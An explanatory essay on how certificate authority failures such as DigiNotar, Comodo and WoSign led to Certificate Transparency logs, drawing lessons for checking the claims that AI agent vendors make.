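# What certificate authority failures teach about verifying AI agent vendors

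## What do certificate authorities and AI agent vendors ask people to trust?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates, which are electronic documents that link a cryptographic key to a website. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities whenever they open a secure page, because a browser cannot tell on its own whether it has connected to a bank or to someone posing as the bank. For years, browser makers accepted authorities based on their reputation and a yearly audit. After a series of failures, browser makers added public logs, public incident reports and the threat of removal.

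Companies that sell AI agents (software that takes actions for its users) now ask for broadly similar trust. They say which AI model they run, what the agent will refuse to do and what happens to the customer's data, and customers mostly have to take their word for it. The history of certificate authorities is useful because browser makers and researchers found ways to check some claims they had once accepted on faith.

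### How a browser recognises a site

Suppose a customer types in her bank's address. The request crosses a café's wireless router and several networks run by strangers, and any of them could answer in the bank's place. Encryption alone does not solve the problem, because the browser could have an encrypted connection to an impostor. The browser also needs some assurance that the key at the other end is the bank's.

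The bank first generates a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret on its server and gives the public key to anyone who asks. The server can use the private key to put a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot forge a new one.

Signatures depend on hashes. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can in practice find two inputs that share a hash. A signer signs the hash of a document rather than the document, so any later change to the document makes the signature invalid. Someone who kept only the hash can also check years later whether a document is the one they saw. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed a statement, and a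 matching hash shows that the statement hasn't changed, but neither shows that it is true.

A certificate is a signed statement of this sort. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the format used on the internet. Each certificate contains the name of its subject, the subject's public key, the name of the issuing authority and the dates between which the certificate is valid. The authority signs all of these.

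When the customer opens the bank's page, the following happens in a fraction of a second:

1. The server sends its own certificate, together with any intermediate certificates that the browser will need.
2. The browser checks that the name in the site's certificate matches the address and that the certificate has not expired.
3. The browser checks the signature on the site's certificate with the public key in the next certificate up, then checks the signature on that one, and so on until it reaches a certificate that it already trusts.
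4. The server signs part of the conversation with its private key. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so this step shows that the server holds the matching key.

Engineers call the sequence in the third step a chain. The site's certificate is at the bottom, a root certificate is at the top, and the ones in between are called intermediates. According to the programming course Boot.dev, validation fails if the server leaves out an intermediate that the browser does not already have, even when the site's own certificate is valid.

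Let's Encrypt, an authority that issues free certificates, publishes its chains. In one of its default chains, an intermediate named YE1 signs the site's certificate, Root YE signs YE1's certificate, ISRG Root X2 signs Root YE's, and ISRG Root X1 signs ISRG Root X2's. A browser that already trusts ISRG Root X2 can stop one link earlier.

Certificate chains have many links partly because a user's software starts out with only a limited number of authorities' keys and, as Cooper and colleagues explain, needs a path from those to everyone else's. The links also improve safety. The documentation of cert-manager, a tool that automates certificates, describes intermediates as the keys that do the daily signing on networked machines, so that the much more valuable root keys can stay offline. This precaution is sensible because a thief with an authority's key could issue bogus certificates that browsers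 would accept, and Cooper and colleagues warn that the effect may be "catastrophic".

### Where the chain ends

A root certificate is signed with its own key, not by a higher authority, so its signature doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Browsers accept it only because it is in the root store, a list that comes with the software. The maker of the browser or operating system decides which certificate authorities are on that list. Cryptography lets a browser check the other certificates in a chain against the root, but trust in the root itself depends on that company's decision.

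The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser suppliers, publishes the *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which set the minimum rules for issuing certificates that browsers will accept. The opening section states that the rules do not bind any authority until the suppliers of browsers and similar software adopt and enforce them.

Ordinary users have little say in which certificate authorities their software trusts, although they bear the risk. Cooper and colleagues designed their standard around the limits of users' "sophistication and attentiveness" and wanted the software to come with its trusted keys already installed. This was probably the only workable choice, because few people could say which of two foreign authorities deserves more confidence.

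A website's owner has little say either. The security writer Zeltser points out in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* that the original design let any authority issue a valid certificate for any domain. A bank could choose its own authority carefully and still be exposed to another authority's carelessness. According to Zeltser, the design assumed that authorities would not issue certificates fraudulently, that browsers would honour the cancellation of compromised certificates, and that the list of trusted roots would stay stable. The system relied on each authority to do its job, which some later failed to do.

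### What a certificate vouches for

Before signing most certificates, an authority has to confirm only that the applicant controls the domain. In one method the CA/Browser Forum permits, the authority gives the applicant a long random value, which the applicant publishes in the domain's records in DNS, the internet's directory of names. The authority then looks the value up, and it has to repeat the lookup from other points on the network in case someone has tampered with the answer on one route. An outsider cannot guess the value, and only someone who controls the domain's records can publish it there.

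The check shows only what was true when it was made. Domains change hands and keys leak, so a certificate becomes less reliable as it ages. An authority can cancel a certificate early by putting its serial number on a signed revocation list, but browsers have not always acted on such cancellations. The CA/Browser Forum has therefore cut the maximum certificate lifetime, which Zeltser puts at 60 months in 2012. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026 and is scheduled to fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

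The basic kind of certificate, called "domain validated", confirms only that the holder controls the domain. MozillaWiki, the wiki of the organisation behind Firefox, notes that the authority makes no claim about who operates the site. A more expensive kind, the Extended Validation certificate, adds a check of the legal entity behind the site. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) limit these certificates to the holder's identity and exclude "the behavior of the Subject". They also disclaim any assurance that the holder obeys the law, deals honestly or is safe to do business with.

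Many users think the padlock icon that browsers displayed next to a site's address means more than a secure connection. For *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Only 11% took the icon to mean a secure connection and nothing else, while 74% thought it meant that "the website is secure" and 51% that it was safe to enter data there. The misreading seems to influence decisions. Among respondents who saw a mock-up of an unfamiliar shop with the padlock, 89% of those who mentioned the icon said they would probably go on with their order, against 63% of those who did not mention it. Respondents were judging static pictures, and the researchers caution that people may pay more attention to the icon in a survey than in daily life. But Google considered the confusion serious enough to remove the icon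 from Chrome. It argued that most phishing sites also have secure connections and so displayed the same lock, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

Companies make a similar mistake when they use public certificates to decide which outside computers may connect to their systems. Ryan Hurst, a security practitioner, describes this practice on his blog Unmitigated Risk and writes that public trust provides "authenticated identity, not authorization". For example, a certificate for a payments domain shows that whoever controls that domain has connected, but not that they are an approved supplier.

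### An agent that pays invoices

An AI agent vendor asks people to trust conduct, which certificates do not cover. Definitions of "agent" vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four properties rather than a new definition. An agent works with little human oversight, pursues a high-level goal by dividing it into steps, changes things in the world through software tools, and copes with instructions that leave details open. In practice, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own and to write to a computer as well as read from it, among other requirements. Drafting a letter to a supplier would not be enough to qualify a chatbot. For the comparison with certificate authorities, a looser definition is enough. An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a user through software tools,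 and an agent vendor is a company that supplies one.

Take an invented case. A furniture maker buys an agent to handle its purchasing. It gives the agent access to the company's email and the power to order payments from its bank account. When a timber supplier emails an invoice, the agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, compares the amount and the bank details, and pays. The vendor has made four promises:

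- The agent pays up to €5,000 on its own and asks an employee about anything larger.
- It runs on a particular version of a particular AI model.
- It ignores instructions that a fraudster might hide in the text of an email.
- The vendor deletes the company's emails after 30 days.

An AI agent vendor may well build on another company's model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products in their index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A vendor that relies on another company's model passes on that company's promises, which it cannot fully check either.

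Certificates protect the furniture maker to some extent by confirming that its computers have reached the vendor's domain when they connect to the vendor's server. But a fraudster can register a domain one letter away from the timber supplier's, obtain a valid certificate for it without anyone breaking a rule, and send an invoice from there. The agent could pay that invoice even if every key and signature involved was valid.

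The vendors' promises also differ in kind from anything a certificate authority signs. An authority states that a party controlled a domain on a certain day, and the domain's real owner knows immediately whether that is true. The promise about hidden instructions applies to future emails.

### Reputation and checking

The furniture maker could rely on the vendor's good name, which is called reputational trust. This is reasonable, because a well-known company has customers to lose and relying on its name costs the buyer nothing. But a reputation can reflect only the faults people discover. If faults stay hidden, a careless company looks the same as a careful one and probably has lower costs.

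An audit helps less if the auditor also depends on what the company chooses to show. Hurst, on Unmitigated Risk, groups audits with the "institutional assurances" that certificate authorities have traditionally offered, and contrasts them with evidence that the relying party can examine for itself. He extends the point to AI agents, arguing that once software makes decisions and calls tools, a written policy matters less than a record of what ran and what constrained it.

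A claim is checkable if an outsider could tell if it were false without relying on the word of the company that makes it. Being checkable protects people only if three conditions hold.

**Outsiders can see the evidence.** The furniture maker's bank statement meets this condition for the €5,000 limit because the bank produces it and the vendor cannot edit it. A payment log on the vendor's own server meets it only if something prevents the vendor from changing the log.

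Checking also requires someone with a reason to look. A supplier who has not been paid will complain within weeks, but one who has been paid twice may keep quiet, and a thousand-line report does not protect the furniture maker if nobody there opens it. Zeltser makes the same point about today's public certificate logs, which expose a bad certificate within minutes, "but only if someone watches".

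Customers need a way to impose consequences when the evidence shows a fault. If the furniture maker finds an unauthorised payment but has signed a three-year contract with no right to leave, the vendor has little reason to change. Browser makers have much more power over certificate authorities because they can refuse an authority's certificates for all their users at once.

Zeltser's slightly different list includes short-lived credentials alongside observability and enforcement. Short lifetimes are valuable because they limit the harm from an undetected error, but they do not help anyone find it.

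The conditions apply to each claim separately, so there is little point in asking whether a vendor as a whole is trustworthy in this sense. The furniture maker can check the spending limit against its bank statement every month. It can test the promise about hidden instructions by sending the agent some trick emails, though a clean result covers only the tricks it thought of. The promise to delete emails is the hardest to check, because a copy the vendor keeps leaves no trace on the customer's side. The furniture maker has a reason to check and may be free to cancel, but it has no evidence to examine. Banks were in much the same position in 2010. They had every reason to look for false certificates in their own names, but there was no public list to search.

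## How did trust in certificate authorities fail?

Any authority in the root store could sign a certificate for any website, so every site was only as secure as the most careless authority in the store.

The risk grew with the number of trusted authorities. Lemos (2013), in *CA Leak Highlights Weakness in Net Security, Again*, put that number in the hundreds. If a hundred authorities each had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 1% is invented, but each extra authority adds to the risk for every website, including those that will never buy a certificate from it.

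The authorities' business model did little to correct this. A site's owner chose and paid the authority, but paying for a more careful one did not make the site safer. The owner needed a certificate that browsers accepted, and every authority in the root store sold one. Visitors bore most of the risk but had no contract with any authority.

DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, earned less than €100,000 from website certificates in the first half of 2011, according to *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), a statement by its parent company, VASCO. It could still issue trusted certificates for any website.

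### Comodo, March 2011

Comodo, a much larger authority, let partner companies order certificates through accounts on its system. On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into one partner's account, created a new user name and ordered nine certificates, including ones for login pages at Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft, two Google addresses and Mozilla's site for browser extensions. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) stresses that the attacker never reached the company's own signing keys. The attacker did not need them, because Comodo's system signed what the partner's account ordered.

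An internal check caught the orders almost immediately, according to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011). Comodo revoked all nine certificates and alerted the browser makers and the domain owners. It knew that the attacker had received at least one certificate, for Yahoo, and had tested it on a site in Iran. By then Comodo's servers were already reporting that certificate as revoked. Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind the attack but called its evidence circumstantial.

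Besides relying on revocation, Mozilla and Microsoft sent out updates that blocked the nine certificates individually, as BTW Media's *Sectigo's Comodo inheritance shows how certificate trust can fail through delegated issuance* recounts. The public learned of the attack about a week after it happened. Jacob Appelbaum, a security researcher who had noticed the new blocks in Chrome and Firefox, finished a blog post about them on 22 March, and Hodges (2011), in *comodo incident report*, linked to Comodo's own account the next day. Before anyone forced it to, Comodo told the people who could limit the damage. No victims are known.

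### DigiNotar, summer 2011

A group of Dutch notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998. By 2011 the Dutch government used its certificates for citizens' logins and for vehicle and real estate registration. The signing servers were in a room that staff could enter only by passing through interlocking doors and then using a hand scan and a PIN code.

The intruder came in through the website. Investigators from the security company Fox-IT, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the route:

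- On 17 June 2011 the intruder took over web servers at the edge of the network, at least one of which ran software with a known flaw.
- One server held a password for a database in the office network, and the firewall let the connection through.
- By 1 July the intruder had tunnelled from there to the signing servers and could operate them by remote desktop.
- The first attempts to sign a certificate followed on 2 July, and the first success on 10 July.

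DigiNotar also kept its signing keys in a separate device, which an employee had to activate with a smartcard. This should have helped, but some servers signed revocation lists automatically, so their keys had to be active all the time.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July. A daily test compared the certificates the company had issued with its back-office records. The test had been out of order, and once it worked again it showed a mismatch. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find and brought in an outside security firm. On 28 July they learned that someone in Iran had been checking whether one of the false certificates was valid. Even so, by the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem, and they told neither Mozilla nor the public.

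DigiNotar missed the most dangerous false certificate, which was valid for every address ending in google.com. The intruder had deleted records from DigiNotar's databases, including the record of this certificate, so the company did not know it existed and could not revoke it. The activity logs were on the same servers, where the intruder could alter them too. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 531 false certificates in those logs but could recover only 333, and they consider the true total unverifiable.

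The normal safeguard then helped the attackers. Many browsers use the issuing authority's server to check whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server followed the standard practice of rejecting only certificates recorded as revoked, so it reported the false Google certificate as valid 654,313 times.

Mass interception began on 4 August, 16 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in, and lasted until 29 August. The attackers most likely planted forged answers in DNS servers, so people who typed a Google address reached the attackers' machines. Most browsers would have shown an ordinary secure connection. The attackers could capture passwords and the cookies that keep a user logged in, read stored email, and use a victim's mailbox to reset passwords on other services.

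Hoogstraaten and colleagues found requests from 298,140 internet addresses, and 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers did not check whether certificates were valid. The address count also measures exposed connections, which may far outnumber the mailboxes that somebody read.

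Discovery of the fraudulent certificate depended on luck. Google had built a list of acceptable keys for its own sites into Chrome, a technique called pinning, so Chrome rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the following evening, about six weeks after it had found the break-in.

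If the attackers had chosen a site whose keys Chrome did not check, the interception could have gone on for much longer. There may have been such cases, because DigiNotar's server also received requests about several other serial numbers, up to 231 for a single number, that matched no certificate the investigators could find. The requests could have come from smaller attacks or from the attackers' own tests.

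On 30 August, DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, said that DigiNotar had followed all relevant rules, that its government business was "completely unaffected" and that the financial impact would be minimal. By 2 September, Fox-IT had found that the intruder had also breached the server behind the government certificates. The next day, the Dutch state publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and put its own director in charge of the company's operations.

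Mozilla, which had exempted the government certificates at the state's request, now rejected those too. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for permanently removing the company: it had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Fox-IT's findings add a technical reason. The intruder could have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so nobody could reliably tell the false ones from the genuine ones.

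A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post. It was the first authority to have its root certificate removed entirely from browsers, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*.

### TURKTRUST, 2011 to 2013

The next failure began in August 2011, when TURKTRUST, a Turkish certificate authority (CA), made a clerical error and issued intermediate certificates to two organisations that should have received ordinary website certificates. An intermediate certificate lets its holder sign certificates for others, and a Google engineer quoted in Dark Reading's *Phony Google Digital Certificate Blocked By Browser Vendors* said it carries "the full authority of the CA". The two organisations could have impersonated any site on the web for about 16 months.

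One of the two certificates was in the name of a Turkish government domain. Microsoft reported, according to The Next Web (2013), that it had been used to create a certificate for Google's sites. Chrome's check on Google's own keys also caught this certificate, on 24 December 2012. Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013) indicates that TURKTRUST found its mistake only after Google shared what it knew. Microsoft reported active attacks, but there is no count of victims comparable to Fox-IT's. Lemos attributes the impersonation to a machine rather than a group, so it may not have been a deliberate attack.

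The browser makers responded more mildly to TURKTRUST than they had to DigiNotar. They blocked the two intermediate certificates. Google also stopped showing Extended Validation status for TURKTRUST's certificates in Chrome, but continued to accept the company's ordinary certificates. Mozilla suspended the inclusion of one TURKTRUST root (Coates, 2013, *Revoking Trust in Two TURKTRUST Certificates*).

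### WoSign and StartCom, 2015 to 2016

Comodo and DigiNotar were victims of a crime, and TURKTRUST made a mistake. WoSign, a Chinese authority, broke the rules on purpose and then denied it.

WoSign's first serious problem was carelessness. Once applicants had proved control of one domain, its free service let them add any other to the order without a check. Stephen Schrauger discovered the flaw in June 2015, when he applied for a certificate for part of a university's website and WoSign also approved the university's main address. He tested the flaw on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and obtained certificates for all of GitHub although he controlled only his own page there.

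WoSign noticed the GitHub certificates the next day and revoked them. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, WoSign did not investigate further or report the problem to Mozilla, and it fixed the flaw two months later only as part of an unrelated update. WoSign eventually listed 33 certificates that it had wrongly issued through this flaw and a related one. Google learned of the problem in August 2016, 14 months after Schrauger's test, when GitHub's security team contacted it (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*).

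The backdated certificates used SHA-1, an old hash function that had become insecure. Industry rules barred authorities from signing new certificates with it from 1 January 2016, and browsers rejected SHA-1 certificates with a later start date. But the authority fills in that date, so WoSign could sign a certificate in January 2016, date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it.

The suspicion became public in July 2016. Wilson's *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date* credits the report to a researcher, Christiaan Ottow. Investigators could now check many certificates in public archives and logs, which nobody could do in 2011. According to Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, these records showed that WoSign's staff normally issued one type of SHA-1 certificate by hand, during Chinese working hours, with fewer issued at lunchtime. But they also showed 62 certificates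 of this type dated Sunday, 20 December 2015, at times scattered across all 24 hours.

Six of the 62 certificates also contained signed timestamps from public logs. An authority has to obtain such a timestamp before it finishes a certificate, so the certificate cannot be older than the timestamp. In these six, the timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the dates WoSign had entered, which is firm proof of backdating. The evidence for most of the rest was strong but circumstantial. WoSign first conceded only eight cases and blamed technical faults. It later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body.

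A case from June 2016 suggests a motive for backdating. Tyro, an Australian payments company, needed a new SHA-1 certificate after the ban. Another payments company in the same position had openly asked the browser makers for an exception. Tyro instead got a certificate from StartCom, an Israeli authority it had apparently never used. The certificate appeared in a public log the day after Tyro's old one expired, but its start date was 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. Mozilla considered it most plausible that StartCom had backdated the certificate to help a customer who was short of time.

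By 1 November 2015, WoSign had bought all of StartCom through companies in Hong Kong and Britain. Mozilla's rules required both companies to report the sale, but they concealed it. In February 2016, WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, wrote that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed. That September, Mozilla published the chain of owners from public company registers. It also reported that StartCom had responded with legal threats when a former employee tried to publicise the matter.

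The certificates provided further evidence. From December 2015, StartCom's serial numbers shared WoSign's quirk of always starting with a digit between 1 and 6. StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

None of this seems to have led to an interception like the one in Iran. The harm fell mainly on the two companies' customers, whose certificates browsers gradually stopped accepting. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) cites the "levels of deception" as the reason for the decision. Mozilla also stopped accepting reports from WoSign's auditor.

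### Silence and reputation

Three of the four authorities knew about the problem before any outsider did. The exception was TURKTRUST, which apparently did not know what it had issued. The owners of the affected domains could not have found the false certificates by searching, because in 2011 and 2012 no authority had to publish what it signed. Google learned of two false certificates in its own name because it made a browser, an advantage that a bank did not have. The four known cases are therefore weak evidence of how many failures there were.

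An authority that discovered a breach also had a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the company would lose a fifth of its business by admitting the breach, and all of it if caught hiding it. Its expected loss is then smaller if it stays silent, as long as the chance of being caught is below one in five. There is no evidence that DigiNotar's managers made such a calculation, and Fox-IT's account suggests that they sincerely thought the danger had passed. But outsiders could not tell an honest misjudgement from a cover-up, and the public had no protection against either, because the company with the most to lose from disclosure decided whether to disclose.

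Reputation had some effect. DigiNotar went out of business within a month of its exposure, and VASCO (2011) expected to lose between $3.3 million and $4.8 million, before any claims for damages. This was a severe penalty for a business that VASCO had described as marginal, but it came after the interception was over, and the people in Iran whose email was exposed got nothing from it. The penalty is also hard to attribute to reputation alone, because browsers had stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, so even loyal customers had to leave.

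DigiNotar kept its place in the root stores and its government work despite public signs that it had been hacked before. When the scandal broke, the security company F-Secure found pages on DigiNotar's website that hackers had defaced years earlier, one of them in May 2009, and that were still online. A high price was not a sign of quality either. Daniel Veditz, who answered readers' questions under Mozilla's announcement, put the price of a DigiNotar certificate at about a thousand euros.

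Reputation worked better among the browser makers, who dealt with the authorities regularly and could compare them. Mozilla kept Comodo and removed DigiNotar, contrasting Comodo's immediate report with DigiNotar's silence. Some readers of the announcement thought Comodo had been treated too leniently, and one suspected that large authorities were too big to remove. Others replied that punishing a company that had admitted its mistake would only teach the rest to hide theirs.

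The second argument is stronger, because browser makers depended on authorities to report problems nobody else could see. But the promise of leniency gives an authority little reason to confess if it is unlikely to be caught staying silent. Mozilla could punish DigiNotar for its silence only because a Gmail user happened to be using Chrome, which flagged the fraudulent certificate.

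## How does a public log expose a bad certificate?

Google learned of DigiNotar's false certificate because a user in Iran happened to have a browser that detected it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates authorities have issued, makes discovery depend less on luck. Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper published the design in *Certificate Transparency* (2013), less than two years after DigiNotar's bankruptcy. A bank can now check the logs for certificates issued in its name, or have someone else check them.

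DigiNotar's intruder deleted records from the company's databases, and the operator of an ordinary list on a website could also delete entries to hide a mistake or please a government. Laurie and colleagues therefore describe the logs as "untrusted" and store the entries in a structure that makes deletions visible.

### A tree of eight certificates

The structure is called a Merkle tree. The log hashes each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash remains. With eight certificates, the tree looks like this:

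```
                      root
                 /            \
           h1234                h5678
          /     \              /     \
       h12       h34        h56       h78
      /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
    h1    h2  h3    h4   h5    h6  h7    h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of the third certificate, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined, and the root is the hash of h1234 and h5678. The root depends on every certificate below it, so changing one letter in the third certificate changes h3, h34, h1234 and the root. The log regularly signs its latest root and publishes it in a short statement called a signed tree head.

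Suppose someone has the third certificate and a signed tree head, and wants to know whether the certificate is in the tree. The log sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Hash the certificate to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 and h5678, hash them, and compare the result with the signed root.

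If the computed root matches the signed root, the certificate is in the tree. The three hashes used in the computation form an inclusion proof. Nobody can in practice invent three hashes that lead from an unlisted certificate to the signed root, because that would require two different inputs with the same hash. In Laurie and colleagues' design, the log also puts one marker byte in front of a certificate before hashing it and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair from the middle of the tree as a certificate.

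The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of certificates the tree can hold. For n certificates, the proof therefore has at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, 30 hashes are enough for a billion certificates. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 960 bytes.

A consistency proof connects a log's old root to its new one, showing whether the log has removed any certificates in between. An inclusion proof cannot show this because it covers only one certificate. Suppose a reader saved the root, h1234, when the log held four certificates. The log now holds eight and sends the reader one hash, h5678. The reader hashes h1234 and h5678 together and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four certificates are all still there, unchanged and in the same order.

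The consistency proof is slightly longer when the old tree was not exactly half of the new one. If the log held six certificates when the reader last checked, the log sends h1234, h56 and h78. The reader can rebuild the old root from h1234 and h56, and the new root from all three. For a log with a billion entries, a consistency proof has at most 31 hashes.

If a log's operator deletes an entry, it cannot produce a valid consistency proof between the new root and the roots that people saved earlier. The operator signed those roots, so it cannot plausibly blame someone else for the contradiction.

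### Why browsers refuse unlogged certificates

A careful authority might log its certificates voluntarily, but a thief with an authority's key would not, so a voluntary log would mostly contain certificates that nobody needed to worry about. Laurie and colleagues solved this problem by having the browser reject any certificate that comes without evidence of logging. An attacker who wants browsers to accept a certificate therefore has to log it, where the victim can find it.

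A log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp for each submission. The timestamp is a promise to add the certificate to the log's tree within a fixed period, which Apple limits to 24 hours for the logs it accepts. It serves as evidence in place of an inclusion proof because logs add entries in batches, and a website's owner doesn't want to wait for the next batch. A browser that asked the log for a proof would also reveal which site its user was visiting.

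The certificate usually contains the log's timestamp, but an authority cannot add anything to a certificate after signing it. So the authority first sends the log a precertificate, a version with a deliberate defect that makes browsers reject it. The log returns the timestamp, and the authority adds it to the real certificate before signing it. Signing an improper precertificate counts as misissuance even if the real certificate never appears.

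Cloudflare, which delivers websites and runs certificate logs, explains in *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) that Chrome, Safari and Firefox accept a certificate only if it comes with proof of submission to at least two logs the browser trusts. The logs therefore contain nearly every certificate that works in those browsers. Hashes and signatures alone could not ensure this, because they protect only what somebody has submitted.

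Public logs are also complete only to the extent that software rejects unlogged certificates. Tong (2026) points out in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* that Chrome and Firefox stop requiring certificates to be logged if their copy of the list of trusted logs is more than 70 days old. The exception presumably keeps outdated browsers from rejecting genuine sites that use newer logs. Much other software that relies on certificates never checks for evidence that they were logged.

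### Who reads the logs

A monitor is a person or service that checks the logs for entries that should not exist. It downloads every new entry, rebuilds the tree to confirm that the entries produce the signed root, and picks out the certificates for the domains it watches. Anyone can run a monitor. Sectigo, the certificate authority formerly called Comodo, runs a free log search site called crt.sh. Cloudflare alerts its customers to new certificates for their domains.

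The domain's owner has to make the final judgement about whether a logged certificate is false, because a false certificate has the same format and valid signatures as a genuine one. An outsider who sees a new certificate for a bank cannot tell whether the bank ordered it. Outsiders can find other faults, such as impossible dates or forbidden hash functions, and browser makers can study an authority's certificates as a whole. Some of the evidence against Symantec, once one of the largest authorities, came from the logs.

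A log entry proves that a certificate is public, but not that it is proper. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue". The logs do not detect it either, because they accept any certificate whose chain leads to a known authority. This requirement keeps out spam and shows which authority is responsible, but a false certificate from a real authority still meets it.

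Detection also comes late. An attacker can use a false certificate as soon as two logs have signed timestamps for it, up to a day before the entry has to appear. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a 2021 revision (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), puts the longest gap at twice the permitted delay, or 48 hours under a 24-hour limit, because the tree head that a log serves may itself be old. A monitor then has to notice the entry, the authority has to revoke the certificate, and browsers have to act on the revocation.

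Detecting a false certificate within two days would have been fast enough in 2011. DigiNotar's intruder signed the first one 25 days before the mass interception began, so Google would have had about three weeks to react. But an attacker who knows about the logs has good reason to act quickly, and an hour may be enough to steal the passwords of a few targeted people.

Publishing every certificate can also help attackers. An attacker who sees a name such as "payroll-test" in front of a company's domain may learn what software the company runs and where to find it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling list this leak among the risks of the system.

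### Split views and failing logs

Inclusion and consistency proofs can show that a log has maintained a tree correctly, but not that everyone sees the same tree. An attacker who controls both an authority and a log can exploit this with an attack called a split view. The authority issues a false certificate for a bank. The log then gives the bank's customers a tree that contains the certificate and gives the bank's monitor a tree that doesn't. All the proofs for both trees are valid, so the bank notices nothing.

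A log can present a split view, showing the bank one tree and a customer another, but it has to sign both trees' roots, which differ. If the bank and the customer compared signed tree heads for the same number of entries, they would have proof of fraud. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and monitors to exchange tree heads routinely, a practice called gossip, and predicted that any split view would be "promptly and publicly detectable". They left the details of gossip to a separate document.

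Laurie and colleagues are much less confident in the 2021 version. They concede that a log can get around the auditing by showing inconsistent views, and conclude that "it is necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party", a significant retreat for a system meant to work with untrusted logs. They describe gossip as a subject of active research and do not define it.

Privacy is a large part of why browsers can't really audit the logs themselves, and Cloudflare cites it as a reason. To check whether a log has added a certificate as promised, a browser has to ask someone, which reveals the site its user visited.

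Under the two-log rule, an attacker has to corrupt two logs as well as an authority. A website's server can send the inclusion proof with the certificate, so the browser does not have to ask for it. A browser can also request proofs for a batch of certificates to hide which one it is checking. Browser makers also supervise the logs. Apple bans logs from showing conflicting views and requires them to be available 99% of the time, by its own measurements. These measures make a split view difficult and risky, but colluding logs could still produce one.

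Logs can also fail without an attacker. A log may sign a timestamp for a certificate and then lose the certificate before adding it to the tree. The timestamp commits the log to adding the certificate, so whoever holds it can prove the failure. A computer error that corrupts one hash just before the log signs the tree's root can be worse, because the published certificates will never produce that root. The operator cannot correct the tree without contradicting its own signature, so the practical remedy is to close the log and open another.

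A log that works correctly may still lack a browser maker's approval. In December 2025, certificate authorities discovered that they had issued certificates with timestamps from logs that Apple did not trust. In the Mozilla mailing list thread *Why didn't apple trust Wyvern2027h1 and sphinx2027h1 ctlog?* (2025), Aaron Gable advised replacing the certificates because they might not work in every browser. But he said the authorities did not have to revoke them, because browser makers had so far kept their policies on logs separate from their rules for authorities.

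Traditional logs are expensive to run, partly because they have to search billions of entries on request. A newer design, static CT, publishes the tree as ordinary files that are cheap to store and copy. Cloudflare has built static CT logs.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare offers a free DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1. Millions of devices use it to find websites' addresses, so an impostor could send those devices to sites it chose. Devices that encrypt their lookups guard against this by checking the service's certificate. That certificate has to contain 1.1.1.1 itself, because a device cannot look up a name until it has reached its DNS service.

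According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes. The other seven stayed valid for 9 to 102 days, and three of these were still valid when the first public report appeared on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate.

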